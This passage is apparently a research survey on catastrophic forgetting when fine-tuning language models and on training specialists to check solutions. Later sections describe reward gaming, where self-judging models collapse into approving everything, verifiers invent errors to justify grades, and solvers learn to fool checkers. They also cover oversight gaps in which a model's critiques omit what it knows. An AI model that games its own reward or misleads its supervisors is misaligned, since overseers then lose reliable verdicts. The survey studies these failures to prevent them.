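All three models solve the problem every time, but the SFT model has moved about fifty times as far from the parent model. By Shenfeld and colleagues' account, it should also have forgotten more.

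In a small image-recognition network, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%. SFT on correct labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning's advantage comes from staying close to the parent model, which SFT can also do with suitable data. In the language models, KL divergence explained less of the variation (71%).

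In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Many reinforcement-learning setups include a penalty for moving away from the parent, but removing it made little difference in most cases. The source of the data mattered more. SFT still caused considerable forgetting when it used correct answers that the parent had generated once, before training. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially.

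### Two challenges to the explanation

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared the internals of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training on science questions. They identified the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that the parent model relied on to answer chemistry questions. About 52% of these heads were still part of the trained model's circuit for chemistry questions after SFT, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its older abilities, even though its outputs had diverged further from the parent's.

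In this case, output divergence alone would have predicted the wrong winner. But the result doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on prompts testing the older abilities, not on the new task. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. They tracked the heads used for chemistry, so the result doesn't show that heads needed for older abilities survived.

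In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from training too aggressively. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools under two SFT settings. The setting with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities. Developers who look only at the new-task score would choose the other setting and not notice the extra forgetting.

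Joshi and colleagues also revisited the setup where Chen, Razin and colleagues had found the most forgetting from SFT. With different settings, SFT matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss on other tasks. This contradicts the earlier finding that a low learning rate prevents SFT from reaching the same score.

On-policy training still had an advantage in law. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that can see the example answer guides the model as it writes its own. When they chose settings for both learning and retention, SFT lost 9.9 points on older abilities after training on bar-exam questions, and self-distillation lost 5.4. After training on science questions, SFT lost less (1.4 points against 3.2) but also learned slightly less.

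Reinforcement learning therefore seems the safer default, but a developer who can only use SFT may be able to avoid most of the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings, though on a smaller model, so poor tuning may not explain every gap between the methods.

### Why estimates range from 2 points to 33

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. Mathematics specialists were an exception. Those made by continued pretraining forgot significantly more than code specialists, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct forgot a lot in many subjects. SFT and reinforcement learning for reasoning looked similar enough that the paper grouped them together, which is some evidence against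 a large general advantage for reinforcement learning.

They counted individual questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, because gains on other questions can hide these losses in an average. Some answers also change by luck. For questions with k options, they estimate the share that go from right to wrong by chance as

(1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) / (k − 1)

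The same correction could help with verdicts, where k is 2. Suppose verdict accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, with 18% of verdicts going from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Chance accounts for 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% in each direction, leaving a loss of 12% and a gain of 2%. But the formula depends on guesses being split evenly between the two verdicts, so it doesn't suit a verifier that accepts nearly everything.

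Tang and colleagues found much larger losses in 19 models fine-tuned for mathematics, coding or nutrition. Scores for general abilities were 33.2 points lower than the parents' on average. Some examples, in percent:

| Specialists and test | Parents | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: recognizes that a request isn't about food | 98.8 | 22.6 |
| Nutrition: replies in the language of the request | 77.3 | 1.9 |
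| Mathematics: solves grade-school problems in several languages | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Mathematics: follows instructions | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Coding: answers questions in a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Coding: answers questions about planning | 77.0 | 65.9 |

The two nutrition scores have a large effect on the average, and without them the mean loss across the other nine is about 24 points. Many of the tests also depend on format or language. The mathematics specialists improved from 11% to 56% on AIME 2024, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to solve grade-school problems. The grade-school test counted an answer only if it followed a set phrase, which probably explains much of the drop in their score.

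By contrast, *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) reports only small losses after Qwen3-8B was trained to write programs in Form, a language for algebra in particle physics. The model's scores fell by 2.6 points on general knowledge and 1.5 on grade-school mathematics. The training set had just 4,633 examples, and training changed the weights only through small add-on matrices. The general-knowledge and mathematics tests would also miss most of the failures that Tang and colleagues found, such as replying in the wrong language.

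The choice of test may affect a study's results as much as the training method does. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the loss was on tests of coding, mathematics and instruction following, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. The starting model also matters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links longer pretraining to more forgetting later, so the same fine-tuning could do more damage to a model that was pretrained for longer.

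A written check is closer to the fragile tests, because the model has to recognize an unusual request, reason through someone else's work and give a verdict. A score based on the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" is closer to multiple choice. If checking follows the general pattern, specialization should harm written verdicts more than these scores.

### Whether these results apply to checking

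None of these comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning tested whether a model could judge a finished solution. Their results would apply to checking only if the parent model could already check solutions reasonably well and if checking declined under roughly the same conditions as the abilities they did test. The latter is plausible because Joshi and colleagues found that most older abilities rose and fell together across training settings.

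But checking work in the specialist's own domain is related to the solving it was trained on. Better solving can help a model check final answers, while the close resemblance between solving and checking prompts could make interference worse. A low KL divergence from the parent model on solving prompts may also be a poor guide to behavior on verdict prompts, since a model could keep writing solutions much as its parent did and still respond differently when asked for a verdict.

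The few experiments that measured verdicts give limited support to the general pattern. SFT made Liu and colleagues' models worse at self-verification, but it mostly damaged their solving as well. The mathematics specialist in *To Mix or To Merge* scored lower at judging science reasoning even though it was trained with reinforcement learning. A model trained this way therefore still needs to be tested.

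### Reducing the damage during training

The easiest precaution is to measure old abilities as well as new ones when choosing training settings. Joshi and colleagues added the gain on the new task to the change in older abilities and picked the setting with the highest total. Using three older benchmarks led to the same choices as using all nine. A developer who wants to preserve the model's ability to check work could include the fixed pool of labelled solutions among these benchmarks. Training loss and the size of the weight changes can't replace the benchmarks, because neither distinguished runs with severe forgetting from the rest.

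Replay mixes earlier data, or text that the parent generates, into the new training data, so the model has to keep handling old kinds of prompt. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting even at high learning rates, which makes training faster than using a low rate to limit forgetting.

Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, used replay with a 120-billion-parameter model. The parent model had generated 22% of the training examples, and the mixture also included some of the parent's original training data. The new model gained 18 points on a test in Welsh and 9 on computer tasks, while its scores on grade-school mathematics and instruction-following stayed the same or rose slightly. Drayson also used a low learning rate and low-rank updates, so replay may be only partly responsible for these results.

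Replay is most likely to protect the kinds of tasks included in the replayed data. Replaying ordinary conversations and worked solutions might preserve a model's ability to follow a request for a verdict, but it gives the model little practice in finding errors. Protecting that skill probably requires replaying examples of verdicts.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how the weights can change. It freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 update adjusts about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Chargeishvili used LoRA with a compressed copy of the parent.

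In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) directly compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. They found that LoRA avoided about 86% of the damage that full fine-tuning did to other abilities and kept 95% of its score on the target task. But LoRA kept only about 5% of the improvements that full fine-tuning happened to bring on other tests. If learning to solve problems would also have improved a model's checking, LoRA could prevent that improvement too.

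### Recovering abilities afterwards

The simplest safeguard is to keep the parent model. In Tang and colleagues' method, the specialist answers first, and the parent then receives that response and writes the final answer. This closed 94.2% of the gap in general abilities and preserved 92% of the specialists' gains. It requires running two models but no further training.

This is not yet evidence that the parent is a good checker. Its instructions are to treat the specialist's response as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. On AIME 2024, the parents alone averaged 11.3%, the specialists 56.0% and the combination 53.8%. The parents must have kept most of the specialists' correct answers, but their review removed more correct answers than it added. To check work, a developer could skip the specialist and prompt the parent directly for a verdict.

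If the specialist has to do the checking itself, it may be possible to repair its weights. Abro and Tahir subtract the parent's weights from the specialist's and split each matrix of differences into components of varying strength. They discard the weak components, which they regard as mostly training noise, and add the strong ones to the parent. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median strength. The procedure takes minutes and needs no training data.

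Across 14 fine-tuned models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, the method restored 80.9% of the performance lost on tests where scores had fallen, and kept 97.3% of the target-task score. Averaging the parent's and specialist's weights restored 76.3%, a difference within the reported margins of error. The more elaborate method was clearly better at keeping incidental improvements, retaining 73% of them compared with 56%. *HyperRepair* (2026) instead adds a correction pathway beside the specialist's frozen weights. Users can switch the pathway off to get the original model back.

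A successful repair doesn't prove that the specialist had kept the ability, because Abro and Tahir's method puts back part of the parent model. This matters little to someone who only wants a working checker, but the repaired model's verdicts still need the same testing as any other specialist's, because a repair that restores general knowledge could leave the model just as likely to accept wrong solutions.

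## Training a specialist that can still check

Keeping the parent model or repairing the specialist's weights can at best preserve the parent's checking ability. To improve on it, a developer has to train the model to judge whether work is correct. In mathematics and code, this training needs no human labels, because the program that rewards correct solutions can also label solutions as correct or incorrect for training a verifier.

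### The recipe in order

Chen and colleagues, whose solving-only training had no consistent effect on checking, also trained copies of the same three models only to give verdicts. Their procedure is a good default, with a sixth step added here:

1. The model attempts 128 problems eight times each, which gives 1,024 solutions.
2. An answer checker compares each final answer with the reference and labels the solution "correct" or "incorrect".
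3. The developer discards solutions that are malformed, far too long or lack a single final answer, along with every problem that the model got wrong all eight times.
4. From the rest, the developer picks 128 solutions to many different problems, half of them correct and half incorrect.
5. The model gives verdicts on these solutions and earns a reward when a verdict matches the label. After the update, the cycle starts again with new attempts.
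6. At each checkpoint, the model judges a fixed pool of labelled solutions by other models, and the developer records its true positive rate, false positive rate and valid-verdict rate.

The last step is necessary because the training reward depends on the model's own solutions, which change during training.

A specialist should practice checking on solutions from the current model, at least if it will mostly check its own work. Liu and colleagues tested this with RISE, a method that trains solving and checking together. When they replaced the model's fresh solutions with ones from a finished solving-only model, solving stayed about as good, but self-verification accuracy dropped significantly. They tested each model on its own solutions, so the comparison favored practice on fresh ones. A specialist that will check other people's work may need some of their solutions in its training too.

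Discarding malformed solutions removes an easy way for the verifier to earn reward, since it can reject a solution with no final answer without checking any of the mathematics. But discarding the problems that the model never solves means the verifier is not trained on those where the model's solutions are least reliable.

The labels also limit what the verifier can learn, because they depend only on the final answer. Chen and colleagues' notation suggests that the verifier sees only the problem and the proposed answer, without the reasoning behind it. Even if the verifier does see the reasoning, this recipe trains it to verify outcomes. A developer who needs a model to find faulty steps has to use labels for each step, such as those in PRM800K.

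### Why half the solutions must be wrong

Without balancing correct and incorrect solutions in the verifier's training data, the reward for leniency grows as the solver improves. The verifier's expected reward per verdict is its raw accuracy, which depends on the share of correct solutions as well as on its true and false positive rates.

Compare a careful verifier, which accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, with a lenient one that accepts 90% and 70%.

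| Share of correct solutions | Careful verifier's reward | Lenient verifier's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Once the solver is right more than about 83% of the time, training pushes the verifier towards leniency. Early in training on hard problems, when most solutions are wrong, it pushes the verifier towards strictness, because always answering "incorrect" earns a high reward. Keeping equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in each batch removes both incentives.

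A verifier could still earn reward through a shortcut, by estimating how hard the problem is, unless the developer balances correct and incorrect solutions within each problem, as in a good test pool. Chen and colleagues instead spread each batch over many problems to keep the model from overfitting to a few of them.

### Training on verdicts alone

Chen and colleagues trained each model for 1,000 steps, either on solving or on giving verdicts. The verdict scores below are for judging another model's solutions, and the solving scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. All scores are percentages.

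| Model and training | Correct verdicts | Problems solved | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, solving | 46.0 | 20.2 | 1,604 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, verdicts | 62.3 | 21.7 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, solving | 55.2 | 28.5 | 3,273 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, verdicts | 65.7 | 29.5 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, solving | 68.8 | 38.9 | 4,458 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verdicts | 69.5 | 38.4 | 1,152 |

Verdict training produced the better checker at every size, but its lead over solving practice shrank from 16 points in the smallest model to less than 1 in the largest. If that trend continues, verdict training may add little to how well larger models check final answers, but three models from one family are too few to tell.

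More surprisingly, the models trained on verdicts also solved about as many problems on average as those trained on solving. One likely reason is that judging a bare answer often requires solving the problem, so verdict training includes much solving practice. At 7B, however, verdict training led to lower scores than solving training on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%) and the AMC competition problems (59.7% against 65.3%), though it led to higher scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500.

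Solving training is also a fairly weak baseline on some of these tests. On MATH-500, Liu and colleagues measured the original 7B chat model at 73.8%, while Chen and colleagues report 70.9% after solving training and 74.7% after verdict training. The two groups used different sampling settings, so small differences between their results mean little, but neither kind of training seems to have helped much there. Both did help on AMC, where the original model scored about 51% in Liu and colleagues' test.

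Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to better checking, which lets a model skip empty checks and correct real errors promptly. When they deliberately corrupted the opening steps of solutions, the verdict-trained model recovered significantly more often than the others, which supports this explanation. But reinforcement learning on solving often makes solutions longer, and verdict training does not push length up in this way. Some of the difference may therefore come from the solving-trained models writing more than before.

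Before verdict training, the 1.5B model's verdicts did not improve a majority vote over 32 answers. After training, they raised the vote's accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500, 1.4 on a set of olympiad problems, and 3.4 on AIME 2025, where the gain amounts to one problem out of 30. Accuracy on a fourth benchmark did not change.

### Mixing, going first and taking turns

A developer who wants a strong solver that can also check solutions has to combine the two kinds of training. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to do this. Mixed training uses both rewards in every update. Verify-first training spends 400 steps on verdicts and then 600 on solving. Alternating training follows every few solving steps with a verdict phase that uses the solutions from those steps. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved.

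| Model | Solving only | Mixed | Verify first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |

Alternating training had the highest average of these four at every size, though by small margins, and training on verdicts alone matched it at 3B (29.5%). Mixed training made the 7B model a worse solver overall. On AIME 2025, the 7B model scored 9.8% with mixed training and 12.5% with verify-first training, compared with 18.1% with solving-only training. Alternating training almost avoided this loss in solving ability at 7B, but at 3B it scored about 3 points below solving-only training on both AMC and AIME 2025.

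These figures suggest that a developer can add verdict training without giving up much solving ability. Because they measure only solving, they don't establish which schedule produces the best checker. Two schedules with nearly equal solving scores could produce very different checkers, so the fixed outside pool is especially useful here.

Meituan, where several of Chen's co-authors work, used a related method on a much larger model. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model built by training experts in separate domains and merging them. When the model's problem-solving stopped improving during reinforcement learning, the system started a phase in which the model judged its own attempts, mainly on difficult cases. To discourage shortcuts, the team also tied each verdict's influence to the quality of the attempt being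 judged.

The team reports that the method sped up training and improved solving, but gives no figures for either. The method was mainly meant to improve solving, so its success shows that verdict phases are practical at that scale but doesn't show how well the model checks work.

### Solving and checking in the same update

In RISE, the model solves a batch of problems, then rates a sample of its own solutions, and both tasks contribute to the same update. A correct solution scores 1, a wrong one −0.5 and one without a boxed answer −1. The model earns a reward for checking when its rating matches that score. Liu and colleagues used 128 solutions for checking alongside 1,024 problems for solving. Increasing the share of checking steadily improved the model's checking, while its solving performance rose, dipped slightly and rose again.

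Checking this way takes extra computation, because the model has to read each chosen solution again and write a separate assessment. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, avoid that cost by having the model write its solution and its verdict in a single output. They report needing 51% to 71% of RISE's training time. One reward covers the whole output:

| | Model calls it "correct" | Model calls it "incorrect" |
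|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong solution | 0 | 0.25 |

Both groups trained Qwen2.5 base models on the same mathematics problems and tested each model on its own solutions. The last column of the next table gives the score of a program that always answers "incorrect", assuming that every solution has a boxed answer.

| Model and method | Problems solved (%) | Correct verdicts (%) | Always "incorrect" (%) |
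|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, RISE | 24.4 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 1.5B, FABSVer | 26.6 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 3B, RISE | 33.5 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 3B, FABSVer | 33.9 | 77.0 | 66.1 |
| 7B, RISE | 42.9 | 69.2 | 57.1 |
| 7B, FABSVer | 44.1 | 73.7 | 55.9 |

Verdict accuracy after solving-only training was 27% to 47%. Most of the solutions being checked are wrong, so a verifier that approves almost everything can gain a great deal by becoming stricter. The large gains from both methods may therefore overstate how much checking improved. The smallest RISE model did slightly worse than a program that rejects everything. The 7B models beat that program by 12 to 18 points, so their verdicts probably do help distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. RISE's voting results fit this pattern. With four answers per problem, weighting the votes by the model's verdicts improved accuracy by 1.9 points at 7B and by 0.2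 at 3B.

FABSVer's lead over RISE is confounded by differences in training. Before reinforcement learning, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the two smaller models on 5,000 correct responses from their 7B model's training, because the small base models had trouble with the output format. They also reset the reference model, which anchors the training, every four passes through the data. Without the resets, the 3B model's verdict accuracy was 70.8%, below RISE's 74.3%.

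Pan and colleagues also observed the shortcut that balancing is meant to prevent. Early in training, their models labeled nearly all of their own solutions correct. The share of correct verdicts still rose because the solutions were improving, an effect they call free-riding. The models started to identify their incorrect solutions only when solving improved more slowly, and verdict accuracy then rose above solving accuracy.

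The reward itself encourages some leniency. Suppose the model believes its solution is right with probability q. Calling it correct earns q on average, and calling it incorrect earns

0.5q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.25q

Calling the solution correct earns a higher expected reward whenever q is above one third. A model that maximizes this reward will therefore approve some solutions that it rates as more likely wrong than right. Giving the same bonus for correct verdicts on right and wrong solutions would move the threshold to one half.

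FABSVer is also limited as a way to train a general checker, because the model practices judging only solutions it has just written. We would need to test it on solutions from other sources to know whether this practice helps it follow an unfamiliar argument.

### When the model's verdict becomes its own reward

In all the methods so far, an answer-checking program decides what is correct. Many tasks have no such program, and *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) shows that letting the model reward itself instead can go badly.

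A 7-billion-parameter Cohere model was trained to follow instructions. Another model first turned each request into a checklist. For example, a request might require the response to consist of three bullet points, name Paris and avoid the word "travel". A verifier then answered yes or no for each item, and the reward was the share of yeses, so a response that met two of the three requirements earned 2/3.

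When one model both wrote and judged the responses, with no safeguards, its score on the IFEval instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The model can raise its reward by writing better responses or by saying yes more often as the judge, and the update doesn't favor either. Dash and colleagues call the result always-yes collapse. It is worse than free-riding, where the labels stay accurate and the verifier eventually has to learn, because after a collapse bad responses get high rewards and solving deteriorates too.

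They used several safeguards together:

- The model judges each item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- It also trains as a verifier on items with known labels.
- Further verifier training uses its own recent responses. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes are yes and as failed if at most 37.5% are. Items in between get no label.
- A penalty discourages yes votes on disputed items in responses that failed the checklist as a whole.

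With known labels, three votes and a strong penalty, the model reached 74.8% after 100 steps. A weaker penalty raised this to 75.6%, adding recent responses raised it to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%. IFEval has only 541 requests, so the differences between these versions could easily be noise. Training on recent responses resembles replay, but uses the model's new mistakes instead of its old training data.

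An outside verifier worked much better. After 500 steps, the same starting model reached 84.2% with a separate 20-billion-parameter verifier and 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. Dash and colleagues also ran 200 steps with a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier, and the trained model ended at 73.8%. Freezing the verifier evidently prevented the collapse, but that verifier wasn't good enough to improve the model.

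These scores measure how well the trained model follows instructions, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it checks work. They are still a strong reason not to let a specialist's own verdicts decide its reward unless some labels come from another source.

The checklist also seems to have helped with checking. The 20-billion-parameter verifier accepted only 48% of the responses that met every requirement when it judged them whole, but it recognized 87% of satisfied requirements when it judged them one at a time. With three requirements and independent errors, it would still approve a fully correct response about 66% of the time.

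### A separate verifier for proofs

Proofs written in ordinary language pose the same problem. DeepSeekMath-V2 solves it with a small number of expert grades and a verifier kept outside the solver's training.

Rewarding the verifier for matching the experts' grades was not enough. A verifier could correctly give a flawed proof a 0 and still justify the grade with an error that didn't exist. The team therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's critiques, and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, on those ratings. It assesses whether the reported problems are real and whether they justify the grade. The verifier's reward became

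format × grade accuracy × critique quality

so an invented error now costs reward even when the grade is right. The average quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy. However, the meta-verifier gave those quality scores, and training had rewarded the verifier for pleasing it, so some of the rise may not reflect better critiques.

The solver had the usual weakness. Asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then made self-assessment part of its reward:

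0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned grade × quality of the self-critique)

A correct proof with an accurate and well-argued self-assessment receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0 if the model presents it as correct and 0.24 if the model honestly describes its flaws. Unlike FABSVer's reward, this one encourages the model to call a proof correct only when it is more likely right than wrong, because the bonus for an accurate self-assessment is the same for right and wrong proofs, leaving aside partial grades.

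The verifier and solver had separate roles but shared much of their training. In each round, the team trained the verifier first, then started the solver from a copy of it. The next round's verifier started from a model that combined both abilities. But the solver's reward came from the verifier, so the solver could not raise its grades by loosening its own standards, the way Dash and colleagues' model did.

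The final model both wrote proofs and checked them. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs, checked each 64 times and revised the best, repeating this for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and when a proof was incomplete, the model usually found the real gaps.

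This is the best evidence that a specialist can become an excellent solver and still recognize flaws in its own work. But the results come from a whole system using a lot of computing power, so they don't show how much the self-assessment reward contributed, or how often the model would accept a flawed proof in a single check.

### What specializing in judgment can cost

Training a model to judge can make it too rigid. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on solutions to about 4,000 advanced questions in mathematics and three sciences. Each verifier was also given the reference answer, so it mainly had to decide whether the solution's answer was equivalent to it.

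The table shows three verifiers on the mathematics questions, each limited to about 4,000 tokens of output. The last column is estimated from the published percentages, which imply that about 36% of the solutions were correct.

| Verifier | Accuracy (%) | Correct solutions accepted (%) | Wrong solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B, trained to judge | 81.6 | 55.8 | about 4 |
| general-verifier, trained to judge | 68.8 | 88.1 | about 42 |
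| Qwen3-14B, general model | 85.4 | 80.1 | about 12 |

The xVerify model rarely approved a wrong answer but rejected almost half of the correct ones. Li and colleagues attribute this strictness to trouble recognizing valid answers in an unfamiliar form. But the model accepted 96.5% of correct solutions in chemistry, so its strictness depended on the subject. Judge training also doesn't always make a model strict, since general-verifier was too lenient.

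Someone who only wants to filter out bad solutions might prefer xVerify. Using it to reward a solver could do harm, because the solver would lose reward for many correct answers and might learn to write only in the forms xVerify recognizes.

More varied training data should help. For *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewrote each reference answer in up to three equivalent forms, for example as a fraction and as a decimal, and used algebra software to confirm that the forms matched. They also varied the wording of the prompts and added examples based on common mistakes that experts had found in verifiers' judgments. The verifier also needs examples in which an equivalent answer is wrong, such as an unsimplified expression when the question asks for the simplest form.

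CompassVerifier can also label a response "invalid" when it breaks off, repeats itself or refuses to answer. Without this label, a developer might mistake a technical failure for a wrong answer.

A trained judge may also depend on the criteria and wording used in its training. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) compared 37 general models with five specialized ones at tasks such as recognizing harmful advice, leaked personal information and false statements. Prometheus 2, a model trained to apply custom criteria, gave unexpected results with the researchers' own prompts, so they had to use its developers' prompt. The other four specialized models were safety filters that use fixed labels such as "safe" and "unsafe".

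Biskupski and Kleber conclude that most specialized models are too limited to be general-purpose judges. Their sample is weak evidence about judge training as a whole, because the safety filters in it are narrow by design. Still, a hospital that trains a verifier on one set of diagnostic criteria should test it again whenever the criteria change, even if the underlying medicine stays the same.

### Choosing by the labels available

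The choice of method depends mainly on who or what can determine whether a solution is correct. A developer can also combine methods, such as training with automatic labels and adding expert labels for the reasoning.

| Labels available | Method to try first | What speaks for it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Use a stronger outside verifier with a checklist, and keep it frozen while the specialist trains | Dash and colleagues gained 10 to 11 points this way, while unprotected self-reward collapsed | The specialist learns the outside verifier's mistakes, and nobody can measure its own checking without labelling a test pool |
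| A few expert labels | Train a separate verifier, and check its critiques as well as its grades. For a smaller project, start with about a thousand worked checks, as for ThinkPRM | Shao and colleagues extended expert grades to many new proofs and trained a solver that could assess its own work | Automatic labels can repeat the verifier's blind spots, so experts need to keep sampling them |
| Automatic labels for final answers | Alternate solving with balanced verdict training on fresh solutions | In Chen and colleagues' tests, alternating solved more problems on average than solving-only training at all three sizes, and verdict training alone improved checking | The model may learn to judge answers without learning to find faulty reasoning |
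| Formal proofs | Let a proof assistant such as Lean give the verdict | A proof that compiles is correct, so specialization can't erode the check | The formal statement may not match the intended problem, and someone still has to check that |

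## Choosing a checker and relying on it for oversight

A proof assistant can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but most of a specialist's work has no such check. So someone has to choose which model's verdicts to use and how much evidence to require before acting on them.

### Supervising work that people can't fully check

Scalable oversight matters when people can't fully evaluate an AI system's work by themselves. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warns that without it, a model rewarded for solutions people haven't checked carefully may learn to write solutions that look right but have flaws people systematically miss.

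A common remedy is to have a model do part of the checking, such as finding a bug, and give the person something easier to judge, such as whether the bug is real. In debate, two models argue opposite sides, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker, trusted model can check.

These methods assume that the help is easier to judge than the work. Saunders and colleagues give an example where this may not hold. How to solve climate change may depend on economic questions, whose answers depend on climate predictions.

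In the main experiment of OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people looked for flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Those who saw critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws. Some of the summaries contained flaws that their writers had planted to mislead readers. People caught the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques, compared with 27% without them. Even with critiques, they missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that takes a person only about ten minutes.

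Experts can do badly when checking harder work. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a clinician judged GPT-4's answers to difficult medical questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong. The clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers and 56% of the flawed ones. Almost all the models tested did better, so a hospital can't assume that a single doctor's review will catch the errors its model misses.

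### What a model can tell and what it can say

A model might correctly reject a solution without being able to say what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues measured this by comparing three abilities: generating answers, discriminating good answers from bad ones, and critiquing them. They put all three on one scale:

- Generation is the average quality of one answer.
- Discrimination is the average quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
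- Critique is the average quality when the model writes a criticism of each answer, a person judges whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

Suppose a single answer is right 60% of the time, the model's own choice between two answers is right 70% of the time, and a choice based on its critiques is right 65% of the time. In that case, the model's choice uses information that its critiques leave out.

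Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries and for 3SAT. On summaries, it was about the same for models of all sizes. For six-digit addition and a reading-comprehension test, the critiques gave better results than the model's own choices. The method may partly explain this reversal, because whoever judges the critiques discards the invalid ones, and a guessed flaw counts in the model's favor if it turns out to be real.

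The gap doesn't show that the models were hiding anything. A model may recognize the style of a writer whose summaries are often flawed without identifying what is wrong with the one it is checking, or it may have learned a pattern that it can't describe.

Either way, a supervisor sees only what the model writes. If a model gives the flawed cosine solution a low score but its critique never mentions the false identity, a person reading the critique may approve the solution. OpenAI considers this gap especially important for models that might try to mislead their supervisors. It is therefore worth recording a checker's score as well as its critique, and having a person review any solution with a low score and no convincing criticism.

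Recchia and colleagues tested newer models on work in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Each model had to label the work as flawed or not and identify any error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at recognizing flawed solutions but much worse at identifying the errors. The best model also varied by field. The Claude models were best at identifying errors in legal arguments, where o3-mini did unusually poorly.

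A lower score for naming errors doesn't by itself show that a model recognizes errors it doesn't name. A coin toss would get half the verdicts right without identifying any errors. The grading was also strict, because another model compared each explanation with an expert's, and two people may describe the same bug differently. In one programming test, human experts gave the right verdict on 92% of arguments about whether a program worked, but their explanations matched the reference for only 60% of the flawed arguments, and for only 26% of those that reached the right conclusion through bad reasoning. GPT-4o's drop is more informative, because the other models faced the same grading and dropped less.

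### Five possible checkers

A developer with a specialist's work to check usually has some of these options:

| Checker | Main advantage | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist itself | It knows the domain and is already running | It accepts the mistakes it tends to make |
| Its parent model | Specialization hasn't changed it | It may be a weaker solver, and it shares much of the specialist's training |
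| A model from another family | It catches some different mistakes | It may know the domain less well, and strong models share many errors |
| A model trained as a verifier | It has practised judging | It may do poorly outside its training domain, and a solver can learn to fool it |
| Tests or a proof checker | The verdict needs no model's judgment | It covers only what the tests or the formal statement cover |

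External checks are usually the best place to start, but they make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checks used in reinforcement learning. In one study, an automated attacker got programs known to be wrong past a popular benchmark's tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. With proof checkers, the weak point is the formal statement. When a system translated answers into formal statements by itself before proving them, only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

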